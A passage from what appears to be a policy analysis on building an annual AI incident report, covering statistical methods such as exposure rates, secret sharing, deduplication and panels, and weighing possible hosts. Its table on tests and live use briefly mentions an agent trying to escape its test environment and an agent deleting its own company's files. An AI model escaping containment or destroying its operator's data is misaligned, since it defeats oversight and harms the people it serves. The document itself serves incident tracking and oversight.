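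Denominators also matter when a contributor reports no incidents. If a developer has none in *n* runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. Zero incidents in 10,000 runs is therefore consistent with a rate of up to 300 per million. A competitor with 20 incidents in a million runs would rank worse by count, yet the first developer's true rate could be 15 times as high.

### Sharing exposure without revealing sales

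Developers may not want to reveal their agent hours, because competitors could use them to estimate sales. The simplest solution is for each developer to give its figure in confidence to the organisation that runs the report, which publishes only the total. If developers don't trust anyone with the figures, they can use a cryptographic method called secret sharing.

Say developers A, B and C had 5, 8 and 11 million agent hours. Each splits its figure into three random parts that add up to the true number, keeps one part and sends one to each of the other two developers.

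| Whose hours (millions) | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 20 | −9 | −6 | 5 |
| B's | −4 | 15 | −3 | 8 |
| C's | 7 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Total | 23 | 8 | −7 | 24 |

Each developer then publishes only the total of the parts it holds. These totals add up to 24 million, but no developer has seen another's figure. (Real systems use much larger random numbers.) The method fails if two of the three developers cooperate, since they can subtract their own figures from the total to find the third. It also can't detect a developer that lies, so an auditor would still have to check the figures against billing records.

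For models that people run on their own computers, surveys of companies could give a rough estimate of use. Whatever the source, analysts should calculate incident rates only from contributors that report both incidents and exposure. If ten developers report incidents but only four report agent hours, dividing all the incidents by those four developers' hours would overstate the rate.

### Combining sources without double counting

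The record would need several kinds of contributors, because none could complete it alone. Developers know the model's version and how many runs it made. Deployers know what access they gave it and which customers were harmed. Incident responders can reconstruct the sequence of events, and insurers know the cost. Regulators receive cases that companies would rather not disclose, and independent researchers find near-misses that might otherwise go unreported.

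The drawback is that several contributors may report the same incident. In the rental agency's case, the software supplier, a forensic firm and an insurer could each send a record, and the database would then count one breach as three.

A separate matching service could find the duplicates without giving victims' names to the analysts:

1. The contributor sends the victim's company registration number to the service, with no details of the incident.
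2. The service returns a code, which is always the same for the same company.
3. The contributor sends the code and the incident record to the report's analysts.
4. Software flags records with the same code, similar dates and the same AI system.
5. An analyst decides whether they describe the same incident.

The analysts should keep each contributor's original entries after merging the records. They could then compare victims' and developers' accounts of who acted, which would show how often victims fail to recognise AI. When one attack hits 40 companies, the analysts can keep 40 victim records and give them all the same event number, so that readers can count either attacks or victims. The number of matches between independent sources would also help the analysts estimate how many incidents nobody reported.

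### Keeping the years comparable

Analysts can tell a real increase in incidents from growth in the number of contributors by tracking a panel, the group of contributors that report in both years. Suppose ten contributors report 200 incidents in the first year and 220 in the second, when four new contributors add 110. The total rises by 65%, from 200 to 330, but the panel's count rises by only 10%. The report should publish both figures and use the panel's for the trend.

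A fixed panel would gradually become outdated because it would leave out new companies. Analysts can avoid this by choosing a new panel for each pair of consecutive years. If one panel shows a 10% rise and the next a 20% rise, the increase over both years is 32% (1.1 × 1.2). Analysts should also publish how many incidents the companies that left each year had reported, since a company may leave after an embarrassing year.

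Better monitoring can also raise the incident count when the actual number of incidents hasn't changed. When a contributor replaces its monitoring software, it could run the old and new versions on the same month of logs. If the old version finds 20 incidents and the new one finds 30, analysts can allow for the difference when they compare the years before and after the change.

### Separating tests from live use

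Bieringer and colleagues include a field that distinguishes a weakness found in testing from an attack on a working system. This is useful but doesn't cover a test that harms outsiders, so the record needs separate fields for where the AI was running and whether it affected outsiders.

| | No effect on outsiders | Outsiders affected |
|---|---|---|
| Test | An agent tries to escape, and the environment blocks it | The Hugging Face attack |
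| Live use | An agent deletes its own company's files | The rental agency's breach |

If these four groups were added together, the developers that test the most would dominate the total. The headline figure should cover incidents that affected outsiders, with tests and live use listed separately. Blocked attempts should go in a separate table, alongside the number of test runs. Contributors should also record whether testers had told the agent to misbehave.

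### Anonymity when there are few developers

Even an anonymous total can reveal roughly how many incidents a developer had when it has only two or three competitors. If developer A had 48 incidents of some kind, B had 9 and C had 3, and the report published only the total of 60, B could subtract its own 9 and learn that A had at most 51, close to the true figure. A rule that every published number must cover at least three companies wouldn't prevent this.

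For this reason, statistical agencies also withhold totals that would let one contributor estimate another's figure too closely. Analysts could combine A, B and C with other developers, or publish a total for three years instead of one. They would also have to check that readers couldn't recover the hidden number by subtracting one table from another.

For incidents as recognisable as the Hugging Face attack, it would be more sensible to ask the developer to approve a named account, or to wait until the facts are public. Vetted researchers could study the other cases in confidence. Bieringer and colleagues suggest using a trusted third party when researchers need secret details to reproduce an attack. They also point out that people can refer to a model by its exact version number without sharing it.

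### Who should run it?

| Host | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A company such as Verizon | Experience and existing contributors | May favour findings that help it sell its services |
| A non-profit organisation | Neither competes with contributors nor punishes them | Needs stable funding and can't compel anyone to report |
| A pool of insurers | Knows costs and the number of policyholders | Misses uninsured losses and most near-misses |
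| A public statistics bureau | Could require companies to supply data | Needs new legislation and protection from political pressure |

Verizon could probably start soonest, because it already has almost a hundred contributors and a working vocabulary. AI developers would make poor hosts, because competitors would have to send them details of their own failures. An insurers' pool could contribute valuable data, but policies that exclude AI would leave gaps in it.

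The strongest long-run case is for a public bureau to collect the data. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which the US Congress set up to review the country's cyber policy, proposed a Bureau of Cyber Statistics in 2020. A bureau with legal powers could collect exposure data from every large developer, including those that would never volunteer it. US law already bars statistical agencies from using confidentially collected data for enforcement, which would address one of companies' main worries. Companies might still doubt that a government would follow that law after a disaster.

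ETSI's *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Global Framework* (2026) offers a way to do without a central host. Anyone could publish a directory of incident collections in a standard format, and other servers could copy it. According to ETSI, existing collections have no common way to find one another or exchange data, and these directories would address that problem. However, somebody would still have to remove duplicates, maintain a panel and add up confidential agent hours.

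A non-profit is probably the best host at first, because it needs no new law and has no power to punish contributors. To stay independent, it should take money from many sources and publish its methods. If too few developers contributed, that would be a good reason to give the job to a public bureau.

### Is a yearly report too slow?

The strongest objection to an annual report is that AI changes too quickly for yearly figures to be useful. The 2026 breach reports included no incidents from the agents that caused trouble that summer. By the time a report shows that a model fails often, its developer may have replaced it. The categories can also become obsolete. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a classification based on the AI methods of a decade ago would put most of today's incidents under "other".

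Publishing more often would solve part of the problem. The host could issue warnings about new attack methods within days and provisional figures every three months, then publish a checked edition each year. A core set of fields would stay the same for perhaps five years and should describe things that outlast any particular technology, such as the AI's role, its access, the dates and the harm. A second set, for details such as the type of model, could change every year. If the host had to change a core category, it could code one year's cases under both the old and new definitions so readers could see the effect.

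Faster releases miss the many incidents that come to light late. Suppose that by March 2028 the host knows of 100 incidents from 2027, and that by March 2029 it knows of 130 from 2027 and 120 from 2028. Incidents appear to have fallen from 130 to 120, but 2027 has had 12 more months for cases to emerge. Counted in the March after each year, incidents rose 20%, from 100 to 120. Insurers routinely make this kind of adjustment, which requires every record to include the dates when the incident occurred and was reported.

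Quarterly counts are also small enough for chance to matter. A rise from 30 incidents in one quarter to 38 in the next would be a 27% increase, but a difference at least that large would occur about a third of the time even if the underlying rate hadn't changed. Quarterly figures would be most useful for spotting new kinds of incident. Judging whether a familiar kind is becoming more common should usually wait for the annual edition.
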